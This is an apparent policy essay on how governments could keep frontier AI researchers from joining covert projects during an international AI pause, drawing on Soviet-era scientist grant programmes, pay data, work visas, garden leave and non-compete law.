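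The total output of American mathematics did not grow much after the Soviet émigrés arrived, because their papers only roughly offset the decline in Americans' papers. Americans whose work overlapped with the Soviets' published less, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Borjas and Doran attribute these losses to competition for a limited number of jobs and limited space in journals.

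A covert AI project would probably be limited by its supply of chips. If it had ten experts but only enough chips to keep three of them busy, the other seven would add little. The first recruits would add far more to a project that had idle chips and nobody who could run them.

### AI companies built by people who left

Researchers who leave a laboratory can build a competing one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, set up the company in 2021 and released the first Claude model to the public about two years later, in March 2023. Elon Musk's xAI started in July 2023 with about a dozen researchers from several laboratories. It released a model within four months, but took about a year and a half to match the leading laboratories, with Grok 3 in February 2025, after it had built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. Both companies needed this long even though they had plenty of money and could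 work openly.

The more recent cases are less uniform. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team of about 30, many of them from OpenAI. The company raised about $2 billion, and its first product, in October, was a service for fine-tuning open models that other companies had trained. One co-founder left for Meta that month, and others returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Despite its talent and money, the company did not produce a frontier model in its first eight months, though we don't know how hard it was trying to build one. The returns to OpenAI show that a former employer can get people back quickly, which makes dispersal easier to reverse.

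In the summer of 2025, Meta hired individuals and small groups from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them packages worth $100 million or more. Its new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after opening. That is probably close to the fastest a newly assembled team could have worked at the time, because Meta already had huge clusters, its own training code and many experienced engineers. A covert project could not recruit openly as Meta did, and its recruits would have to disappear from their previous lives.

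Trade-secret cases provide more evidence about what people take than about how quickly it helps a new employer. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Neither case established that stolen material had sped up a model's development.

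In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while setting up a company in China. Google took more than a year to discover the copying, even though he still worked there and was using its network. His company did not become a frontier developer. The files seem to have been of limited use without the chips and people to go with them, although one failed company is weak evidence.

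### What a few people could do with eight chips

Some research needs little hardware. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of recent innovations. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used, and worked out from the original papers how much hardware each had required. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

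Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation in total, but some of these needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's memory among chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, for example.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing hardware research needs. Published papers seldom include failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale often appear in other papers or not at all. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half the innovations may not account for half the progress. Hardware use more than doubled each year, and if that trend continued, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. However, Barnett also argues that researchers with few chips would waste less and look for ideas that suited small machines.

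Testing at scale is still the main obstacle for a small group. Scher cites a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, as evidence. This makes former frontier staff more valuable to a project that is short of chips, because their old employer has already run the large tests. Staff who remember which ideas failed can save a new employer from repeating them, but they can't help in this way with ideas that nobody has tested yet.

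Training a complete model takes far more hardware than developing one method. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about 57 days on that cluster and about 40 years on eight of the same chips.

Better methods can reduce the computing needed to train a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for its model, and performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Meta may have had reasons to train its model in a simpler way. But if even part of the gap came from methods, an employee who took them to a project that already had a cluster could help it as much as thousands of extra chips would.

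A small group could do more damage by improving an existing model. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach the MIRI draft's cap on post-training in about five months, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. Barnett did not study post-training, so we don't know how much capability a group could gain this way. For a few people working in secret, though, a post-training specialist with a good open model would probably be more useful than a pre-training expert.

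### A hidden project with a state behind it

A government could hide far more than eight chips. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement estimates how much computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. The estimate, as quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence.

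The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than 700 times the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. That figure is for 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario, and it does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later. If the same percentages applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's survey, a state could hide roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The AI Futures Project, which published the plan, says that its uncertainty is substantial and that team members had different intuitions.

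Even so, the project might be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the team's calculation that a country with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Most of the delay would come from having far less computing power than a normal frontier effort.

It is uncertain how far that calculation applies to a training pause. Under Plan A, companies would keep training models up to an agreed ceiling and would have to publish their research. Former staff would have fewer secrets to sell, but a covert project could read the new research. The plan is therefore designed to get most of its progress from more chips because, as someone wrote in a reply in the same discussion, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A pause on MIRI's model would also restrict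 research, which would leave less to read and make what former staff know more valuable.

Dispersal would matter less to the United States and China, which already have frontier researchers at home and could call on them whether or not their teams had stayed together. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects both governments to be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could. A country with several thousand chips and no frontier company would gain more from a dozen foreign recruits, who might be its only source of experience with large training runs, though it would have fewer chips for them to use.

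### How many would break the law

Most people who leave would probably do nothing forbidden. Scher expects that penalties for restricted research could include prison. Companies and individuals would fear being caught, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its level before the agreement. He calls the figure speculative and thinks it depends heavily on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

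If 1% to 10% of the effort remained, that would be equivalent to 50 to 500 of the leading companies' 5,000 technical staff working full time. David Luan would have trusted about 150 people to lead a frontier project, which is within that range. But effort includes money and computing power as well as people, and what remained could be scattered among groups unaware of one another. Fifty people spread across 20 countries would be a much smaller threat than if they all worked in one building.

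History gives some reason to expect that most people would not take dangerous work after a team disperses. Fewer than one in ten of the Soviet mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data emigrated, even after the Soviet Union and their salaries collapsed. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the data count only émigrés who kept publishing abroad. Emigration was also legal, and foreign universities welcomed them. In a later survey of Russian scientists, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, but saying so is a much smaller step than accepting a job there.

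However, the people who leave may be better researchers than those who stay. Before they moved, the mathematicians who went to the United States had published on average ten more papers than those who stayed. Good researchers get better offers, and a covert project would make its best offers to the people it most needed. If 2% of a dispersed workforce joined such projects, they could account for much more than 2% of the workforce's ability.

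The threat of prison also works poorly when a government orders the violation, so intact teams are a worry as well as scattered ones. A state that kept 500 researchers together and then broke the agreement could use all of them at once, except any who refused. A foreign project that wanted even 50 people from a dispersed workforce of 5,000 would have to find and persuade one in every hundred, without any of the others reporting the approach.

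## Paying idle staff to stay

A government could make offers from covert projects less tempting by paying retention stipends to the people those projects would want, as long as they stayed with their employer or in approved work. One large precedent came after the Cold War, when Western governments and Japan spent about two decades paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research at home.

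### The terms of the bargain

AI companies could pay the stipends from what they earn on existing models. They would have a reason to pay, since they would want their teams back when the pause ended, but a company short of cash would probably cut idle staff first. Government money would be safer, although a new government could cancel it. Parties to a treaty could also pay each other's researchers, as in the Soviet case, but Congress seems unlikely to pay staff at DeepSeek, and Beijing seems unlikely to allow it.

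A list of 150 leaders would miss engineers a covert project would need, and a list of 5,000 would include many people no such project would try to hire. Either way, governments should base the list on who worked where before they announced the scheme. Otherwise companies could hire people just to get them onto it.

Taking a frontier job elsewhere would plainly break the agreement, but teaching and consulting are harder to cover. Parrish and Robinson (2000) noted that Western governments first worried about Soviet weapons experts emigrating, but that the problem was increasingly institutes in the former Soviet Union training foreigners. In July 1998, for instance, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security. A stipend that only required people to stay put would not have prevented such training.

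Stopping someone's pay is a weak penalty if they are leaving for a better offer. The payer could withhold part of the pay until a later date. If staff earned $1 million a year and received half of each year's pay only at the end of the third year, anyone who left after two years would forfeit $1 million. The payer should fix the payment dates in advance, because staff who got their money when the pause ended would profit from ending it early.

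Staff paid to stay could sit idle, which would make their compliance easier to check, or do approved work, which would keep them in better practice. People who joined a frontier company for the research may not stay long if they have none to do. The Soviet programme paid people to do approved work.

### Grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The agreement took provisional effect in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. The founders feared that weapons scientists who had lost their pay might sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

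*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives the best description of how the money reached people. It is a review of both centres by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Scientists wrote a proposal for civilian research, and their institute sent it to their government. If that government approved, the centre passed the proposal to the funders. American officials then asked outside scientists about its merit and checked it for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also launch several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.

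The centres paid scientists directly, into personal bank accounts, after checking their institutes' financial reports. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Even someone who worked the maximum of 220 days could earn less than $5,000 a year.

By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects employing about 9,700 senior scientists. Nobody knew what share of all senior weapons scientists this was, because estimates of how many there were when the Soviet Union collapsed ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never sent the Moscow centre a proposal, so the Americans could not reach their staff. An AI scheme that relied on governments to nominate people would have the same weakness, since a government planning a covert project could leave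 its best people off the list.

Staff from the centres visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in confidence and compared timesheets with the accounts, but they had to give 20 to 35 days' notice. The worst violation the Ukrainian centre had found was a scientist who claimed pay for days spent in hospital.

GAO was more concerned about the scientists' unmonitored time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists spent 100 days or fewer on American-funded projects. The agreements did not stop them from working for their institutes the rest of the time, and in Russia that work could include nuclear weapons research. A stipend for AI staff would have to cover all their working time, or at least let inspectors see what they do in the time it doesn't cover.

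The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that the Moscow centre had spent more than $860 million on projects by 2012, with about 74,000 participants. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives a total of more than $1.6 billion and 80,000 grants, including later work in other parts of the world. These totals work out to about $12,000 per participant and $20,000 per grant over the centre's whole life, including equipment.

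It also depended on Russia's consent. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that Russia had been signalling for more than a year that it would withdraw. Russia stopped hosting the centre in 2015 and has since accused it of involvement in biological weapons. The ISTC denies this and points out that Russian officials approved the projects in question.

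### Whether the grants changed anyone's mind

*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) called the centre a success because it had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home. But most of them might have stayed without the grants. To find out, we have to compare scientists who got grants with similar scientists who didn't.

For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, about a fifth would consider working in states such as Iran or North Korea. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those who had never applied or had been turned down. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go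 than the others.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap is large, but a survey taken at one time can't show that the grants caused it. Scientists who sought Western partners may already have been less attracted to Iran. The 12% of the sample who had applied and failed would make a fairer comparison group, but they number only about 70. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed the staff of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories. The State Department programme behind the grants also paid for the survey.

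We can be more confident about cause and effect in another grant programme, although it was not aimed at weapons scientists. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's pay, to more than 26,000 basic researchers in the former Soviet Union. Applicants with three publications in recognised journals since 1988 qualified if they also met a few other conditions, such as having a low income. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who just met the publication rule with others who just missed it because one of their three papers came out in 1987. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so later differences probably came from the grant.

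For scientists near the cut-off, the grant more than doubled publications over the next few years. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by about 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. The grant kept people in science outside Moscow but made no clear difference to retention in the capital, where other jobs and funding were easier to find.

Across the whole sample, the grant's effect on emigration was not statistically significant. Among Moscow scientists who stayed in research, the grant appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points. That can't be taken as a typical effect, because only about 10% of the scientists just below the cut-off emigrated.

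Ganguli also studied a further $1,000 that the foundation gave top scientists to share with their research teams. It raised the leaders' output by about 8%, but also made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate, perhaps because continued success brought offers from abroad. Their probable team-mates were more likely to stay in science until 1997, but not afterwards. Ganguli compared the leaders with similar scientists who had not received the money, which is weaker evidence than the cut-off provides. The team-mates were also a small group, identified from co-authorship. Still, the result suggests that funding an AI team's work might not hold the team together, because good work could make its members easier to poach.

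Auditors can more easily check who got the money. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a sister programme, the US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which made some of its payments through the Moscow centre. GAO obtained usable payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 54% did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received 40% of the pay. GAO also found that 15% of all participants were born in 1970 or later, which made them too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152.

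These shares may not hold for the whole programme, because GAO did not choose the projects it reviewed at random. Participants also described their own backgrounds, and some may have left out secret work. Even so, the programme clearly paid many people who were never a proliferation risk. Officials at AI companies could check names against published lists of contributors, which the Energy Department never had, but being on such a list is weak evidence of what a person can do.

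### What it would cost for AI staff

Stipends of $1 million a year for each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would cost $5 billion a year. Paying 150 essential people $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion. These are round numbers, and judging by recent pay data, both could be too low.

*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2 million a year. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026) relayed the Guardian's report on figures published by OpenAI's British subsidiary, which paid its 110 employees £87 million in wages in 2025 and granted them £168 million in shares. That averages £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before. The average for frontier researchers is presumably higher, because the office also employs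 sales and policy staff, and researchers earn the most.

Pay at the very top is less certain. According to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an Anthropic co-founder confirmed Meta's reported $100 million offers of 2025, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The last row of the table assumes that the $100 million is a package spread over four years.

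| Basis | People | Per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure for all technical staff | 5,000 | $1 million | $5 billion |
| Round figure for essential staff | 150 | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI UK, wages only | 5,000 | $1.04 million | $5.2 billion |
| Anthropic, average staff cost | 5,000 | at least $1.2 million | at least $6 billion |
| OpenAI UK, wages and shares | 5,000 | $3.1 million | $15 billion |
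| Reported Meta offer over four years | 150 | $25 million | $3.8 billion |

The totals assume Western pay for everyone, but about a fifth of the contributors MIRI's drafters counted worked for Chinese companies, which probably pay most people less. A headhunter quoted by 宁明亮Seerning said ordinary offers to new doctoral graduates of leading Chinese universities were two to three million yuan ($300,000 to $450,000), though the companies have not confirmed such figures.

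The industry could afford any of these sums. 宁明亮Seerning writes that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, and $15 billion is about 2% of that. A government would find these sums much harder to justify. The cheapest scheme in the table would cost almost as much in one year as the ISTC reports for its entire history.

### Staff who can afford to leave

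The Moscow centre could influence people with $22 a day because that was more than five times the average wage and many of their institutes had almost stopped paying them. Many AI researchers, by contrast, could live for years on what they have already earned, and banks, technology companies and start-ups would be glad to hire them. They look more like the Moscow scientists in Ganguli's study, who had other options, than the provincial ones whom $500 kept in research.

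However, a pause would reduce what other employers pay. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the highest AI salaries measure what a company would lose if a rival got the person, so the premium disappears when the race ends or the bottleneck moves. If every frontier company stopped training, none would pay $25 million a year for a pre-training specialist, and the stipend would only have to compete with pay for ordinary jobs.

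Roughly, someone will stay if:

stipend + value of staying ≥ outside offer − cost of accepting it

The value of staying includes liking one's colleagues and hoping to resume frontier work. If a researcher values this at $500,000 a year and a hedge fund offers $2 million, a stipend of $1.5 million is enough to keep them, assuming that changing jobs costs nothing. If a covert project offers $20 million, the same stipend is enough only if the researcher would need at least $18 million a year to accept the risk of prison and the wrongness of the work.

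Outbidding a determined state would be very expensive. Stipends are better suited to stopping the gradual loss of staff to lawful employers. Law and conscience would have to keep most people from joining covert projects. The grants to former Soviet scientists addressed a different danger, that poverty would drive people to accept offers they would otherwise refuse.

High pay has not stopped AI staff from leaving, even during the current boom. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI figures cited by 宁明亮Seerning. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, but mostly because its research staff had grown by about 150%. Turnover would probably fall in a pause because fewer frontier jobs would be available. Even so, some of the best people would leave, as they did from Soviet mathematics. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*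 found the same pattern across Russian science, where the emigrants were also younger. A flat stipend would appeal most to people with the weakest outside offers, so a team might keep its size but lose its most important members.

### Why employees might stop a company from pausing

Staff can also affect whether a company pauses at all. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* (2023), an online essay about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, considers one company that stops training while its rivals continue. The people who train its frontier models then have little to do. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections within the company, so they can rally their colleagues against the decision, or take their knowledge to a rival that has not paused. Executives who expect this have a strong reason never to pause. The essay compares the possible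 backlash to the one at OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

As remedies, it suggests that a company run an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause and warn staff if one looks likely within a year. The company could also keep a plan for moving people to other projects, and offer unhappy employees paid time off, possibly for several years. It could praise small personal sacrifices as part of a culture of safety, and agree with other companies to pause together.

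Commenters thought the essay had missed a large part of the problem, because companies pay staff partly in shares. If investors expect profits from better models, a halt makes those shares less valuable. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, shares made up about two-thirds of pay in 2025. If those shares lost half their value, total pay would fall by a third with wages unchanged, and employees would lose far more on the shares built up in earlier years.

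One suggestion was to pay staff mainly in cash and buy back their existing shares. This would remove a reason to oppose the pause, but it would also give them the money to leave as soon as it began. Shares that employees receive only if they stay would discourage them from leaving, but give them a reason to oppose the pause. Such shares could keep a team together cheaply during a short pause, since the price might recover when training resumed, but few people would wait through a pause of 20 years.

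Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes this more pressing. It filed its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If investors believed this, they would value the shares much lower during a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that Anthropic created to help govern the company. Staff could therefore have formal power over a pause, as well as being able to threaten to resign.

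Other commenters thought the essay exaggerated the disruption. Software companies reorganise often, and people who run servers or clean data can carry on much as before. A company could also give every employee a "pause role", a research project they would join if training stopped. This would work best if many of its staff already worked on safety, because the others could then join existing groups. But the right projects might depend on why the company had paused, which would make detailed planning difficult.

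The harshest critic of paying idle staff thought it would achieve little. The critic argued that frontier skill is scarce because only a few thousand people have had access to large clusters. If a company idles its experts, tens of thousands of others will learn the same skills, and AI systems may replace researchers anyway. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause by one company. But under a treaty that controlled large clusters, newcomers would have few chances to learn, and staff would have no lawful frontier rival to join. Employees would still have reasons to lobby against the treaty before their government signed it, and the promise of a stipend might persuade some of them not to.

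### Paying to preserve the danger

A stipend creates moral hazard if it encourages the behaviour it is meant to prevent. American officials knew that their grants could keep open weapons institutes that might otherwise have run out of money. In a later GAO audit, officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes interviewed said American money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. According to Bellona (2008), Congressman John Dingell said the audit raised the question of whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists.

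Paying the staff of an institute can also free up a government's own money for other uses. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reported that some lawmakers worried about indirectly aiding Iran's nuclear programme, because some of the institutes supplied expertise for a reactor that Russia was building in Iran. In UPI's *Analysis Proliferation program effective*, a State Department official conceded that a dollar given to Russia could release another for other purposes. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, replied that nothing in the US programme encouraged Russia to help Iran, and that Russia already had any technology it might pass on.

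The same reply partly works for AI. Stipends would not give the United States or China skills they lack, but they would relieve a government of paying to keep a team ready for a breach. This risk is greatest if foreigners or an international fund pay, and smallest if each country pays its own staff.

Companies could also exploit the scheme by claiming that every employee is essential if the payer gave them a fixed sum for each one, much as the project with 27 proposed participants grew to 152. Paying individuals from a fixed list would limit such inflation. It would also help to decide in advance when payments stop. By 2007 a senior Russian official said that his country's scientists no longer posed a risk, but the Energy Department had no plan for ending its programme and had extended it to Iraq and Libya. It was still funding projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered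 able to manage without help.

### Fairness to other workers

Many voters would resent a scheme that paid some of the world's best-paid people not to work. The average OpenAI employee in Britain received 58 times the median full-time wage in 2025. A stipend of $1 million would still be about 19 times that median, while a worker who lost a job to AI would get ordinary unemployment benefits. The scheme would also reward researchers who had carried on with the work and give nothing to those who had resigned earlier because they thought it too dangerous.

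Governments sometimes pay people because of the harm they could do, as they did with the Soviet grants. But foreigners paid for those grants, and the recipients were poor. For AI, a levy on the companies would be easier to defend than general taxation, especially if recipients did safety research or other work of public value. A government could also cap the stipend at, say, $300,000, which would bring the cost for 5,000 people down to $1.5 billion. The cap would make the scheme fairer but less effective, because the people with the best outside offers would probably leave.

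### Staff on work visas

Many researchers in the United States could lose the right to stay there if they lost their jobs. The Global AI Talent Tracker, compiled by the think tank MacroPolo, suggests that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but many others hold visas such as the H-1B, which ties a skilled foreign worker to a sponsoring employer. If the job ends, the holder generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

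If companies closed their training groups without making arrangements for staff on work visas, some of them would have to leave the country within about two months, whatever the government's policy on keeping teams together. An H-1B visa covers a particular job, so even a generous government stipend would not preserve it for someone who no longer had an employer. Several years of paid leave might not preserve it either. Approved work with the same company would be safer, if it was close enough to the job on the visa or the company filed new papers.

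The simplest solution would be a special residence permit for all foreign staff on the stipend list. If the permit lapsed when they left approved work, it would do more than money could to keep them from quitting, but it would also make them afraid to report violations by an employer who could end their right to stay. If it lasted for the whole pause regardless of employment, they could speak more freely, but they could also quit without losing that right.

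## National garden leave for AI researchers

Unlike a retention stipend, garden leave pays people to stay away from certain work. In the usual case, an employee resigns, and the employer keeps paying them through the notice period but tells them to stay home. They are still an employee during that time and may not work for a rival. By the end of the notice period, they know less about the employer's current plans, and a colleague has had time to take over their work.

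A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining or starting a competing business for some months after employment ends. In Britain and most American states, the employer need not pay them during that time. *Shorter, smarter or scrapped*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes garden leave as in effect a paid non-compete. Employers can also impose a non-compete after garden leave. Jonathan Boyers, KPMG's former head of corporate finance in Britain, joined a rival in 2024 after 12 months of garden leave. Boyers said in a post reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that KPMG then sought to use a non-compete to stop him working in Britain, so he started the new job in Dubai.

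### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is based in London and uses both restrictions there. Staff working on its Gemini models often face six months out of the industry, and senior researchers may face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some receive full pay during this time. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively. Critics quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) thought the rules might drive researchers abroad.

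One former employee told reporters that no company wants to hire someone who can't start for a year, because a year is "forever in AI". The field's speed also makes garden leave useful to Google, since what the researcher knows about Gemini goes out of date during the leave. Garden leave would work less well in a pause that slowed the whole field, because that knowledge would stay current for longer.

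In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, many of them at AI start-ups, sent the British government a letter asking it to curb non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). Former DeepMind staff founded Inherent Labs, the start-up that published the letter (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). The signatories warned that if ministers dealt only with non-competes, companies would find other ways to hold on to people.

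### What a national scheme would change

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for national garden leave, so it is best understood as an extension of what DeepMind and the banks already do. The closest proposal, from the 2026 online essay *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, is for researchers to jointly and voluntarily stop work on AI capabilities. They could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or come to work but do only safety research. The researchers would organise this themselves, without public money or a legal ban.

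A national scheme would differ from private garden leave in four ways. A public body would pay, so a company could not cut the leave short because it wanted someone back. The ban would cover frontier work for any employer, including the old one. The leave would last as long as the pause, so nobody could know its length in advance. Finally, the whole team would go on leave at once, whereas private garden leave takes one person from a team that keeps working.

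It isn't clear what the personal ban would add, since a pause would already forbid everyone in participating countries from doing frontier training. The ban would matter mainly for jobs in other countries and for domestic work that may or may not fall under the pause. Even in those cases, much of the benefit might come from the pay, which lets people turn down an employer they have doubts about.

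A scheme's effect would also depend on what other work people on leave could do. A narrow ban would let a pre-training specialist stay in practice by building models for a drug company. A ban on all AI development would let their skills fade, but it would also take several thousand capable people out of medicine, science and safety research. Governments could allow other work but deduct what people earn from their leave payments. German law does something similar for private non-competes, reducing the compensation once it and pay from a new job together exceed 110% of the old salary.

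### The law in five places

Most existing law limits what an employer can ask for in a contract. The table compares the main rules for well-paid technical staff, including those of two American states that allow more than California does.

| Place | Can an employer enforce a non-compete? | Longest usual term | Pay the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, wherever the employee signed it | None | None |
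| Massachusetts | Yes, but not against people it has laid off | 12 months | Half of base salary, or another agreed benefit |
| Florida | Yes, with especially strong powers for high earners | Four years | None for a non-compete, full base salary for garden leave |
| Britain | Only if a court finds it reasonable | 12 months, except in rare cases | None for a non-compete, normal pay for garden leave |
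| China | Yes, for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets | Two years | Monthly compensation, by default 30% of former pay |

California matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are there. An employer there can offer to pay someone through a long notice period, but it can't easily keep anyone who would rather quit. In Massachusetts, a company that closed its training group at the start of a pause and laid off the staff would lose the right to enforce their non-competes.

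No US federal rule settles whether employers can enforce non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on them in 2024. A Texas court set the ban aside before it took effect, and the FTC gave up its appeal in September 2025. That month, it also opened a public inquiry into non-competes, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

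That British paper set out several options for reforming non-competes, from capping them at a few months to banning them completely. Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform back on the table* points out that the main options did not include compulsory pay during a non-compete, as in France, Germany and Italy. On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation, but Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted that he gave no detail of how it would work. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Burnham also wants to act against long notice periods, which make long garden leave possible. But Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to respond with more garden leave, and the Department for Business and Trade mentions that as a possible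 benefit because the worker at least gets paid.

These rules would not necessarily stop a national scheme, because they restrict private contracts and a legislature can make exceptions to its own contract law. Congress could override California's ban by statute. If a federal agency signed agreements with researchers without such a statute, a California court might well refuse to enforce the part that kept them from working. American courts usually let the government restrict an occupation when it has a plausible reason, but a ban that also covered publishing or teaching would raise free speech questions.

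China already has something close to national garden leave. Under its state secrets law, people who leave posts with access to secrets may not take certain jobs or travel abroad without permission for a set period, usually one to two years for ordinary secrets and three to five for the most sensitive. Beijing could probably apply this to frontier AI staff without a new law by classifying their work. The United States has a narrower restriction. Since 2022, people who leave certain intelligence posts may not work for a foreign government for 30 months, and the US government doesn't compensate them for the restriction.

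China could impose a five-year leave more easily than the United States, because it could do so largely by administrative decision, while the American government would need a new statute and would then have to defend it in court.

### Whether such bans hold people

The best-known test of how non-competes affect job moves comes from Michigan. The state had refused to enforce them since 1905, but a 1985 competition law repealed that rule, apparently by accident. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. The drop was larger among inventors with narrow specialities or skills specific to their company, and many frontier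 researchers have both.

Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction in 2015, when it banned non-competes for employees of technology companies. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that job mobility among technology workers rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

These effects are modest for a legal ban, but they understate a ban's effect on the people it covers. Both studies average over everyone in the group, including workers who never signed a non-compete. If half had signed, and the others behaved as before, the effect on those who signed would be twice the measured average. The studies also count all job changes, including moves to employers that don't compete.

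Much of the effect of non-competes may come from workers' caution. The Department for Business and Trade is concerned that workers obey clauses no court would uphold, because the loser of a case generally pays the winner's costs. In a YouGov survey for an earlier consultation, about half of the respondents thought their employer was likely to enforce a non-compete. *The Firm Strikes Back* (Marx, 2011), which used interviews and a survey of engineers, found that people under a non-compete were more likely to leave their technical field for a time to avoid a lawsuit. This harms the engineers, but it would suit a government that wanted frontier skills to fade.

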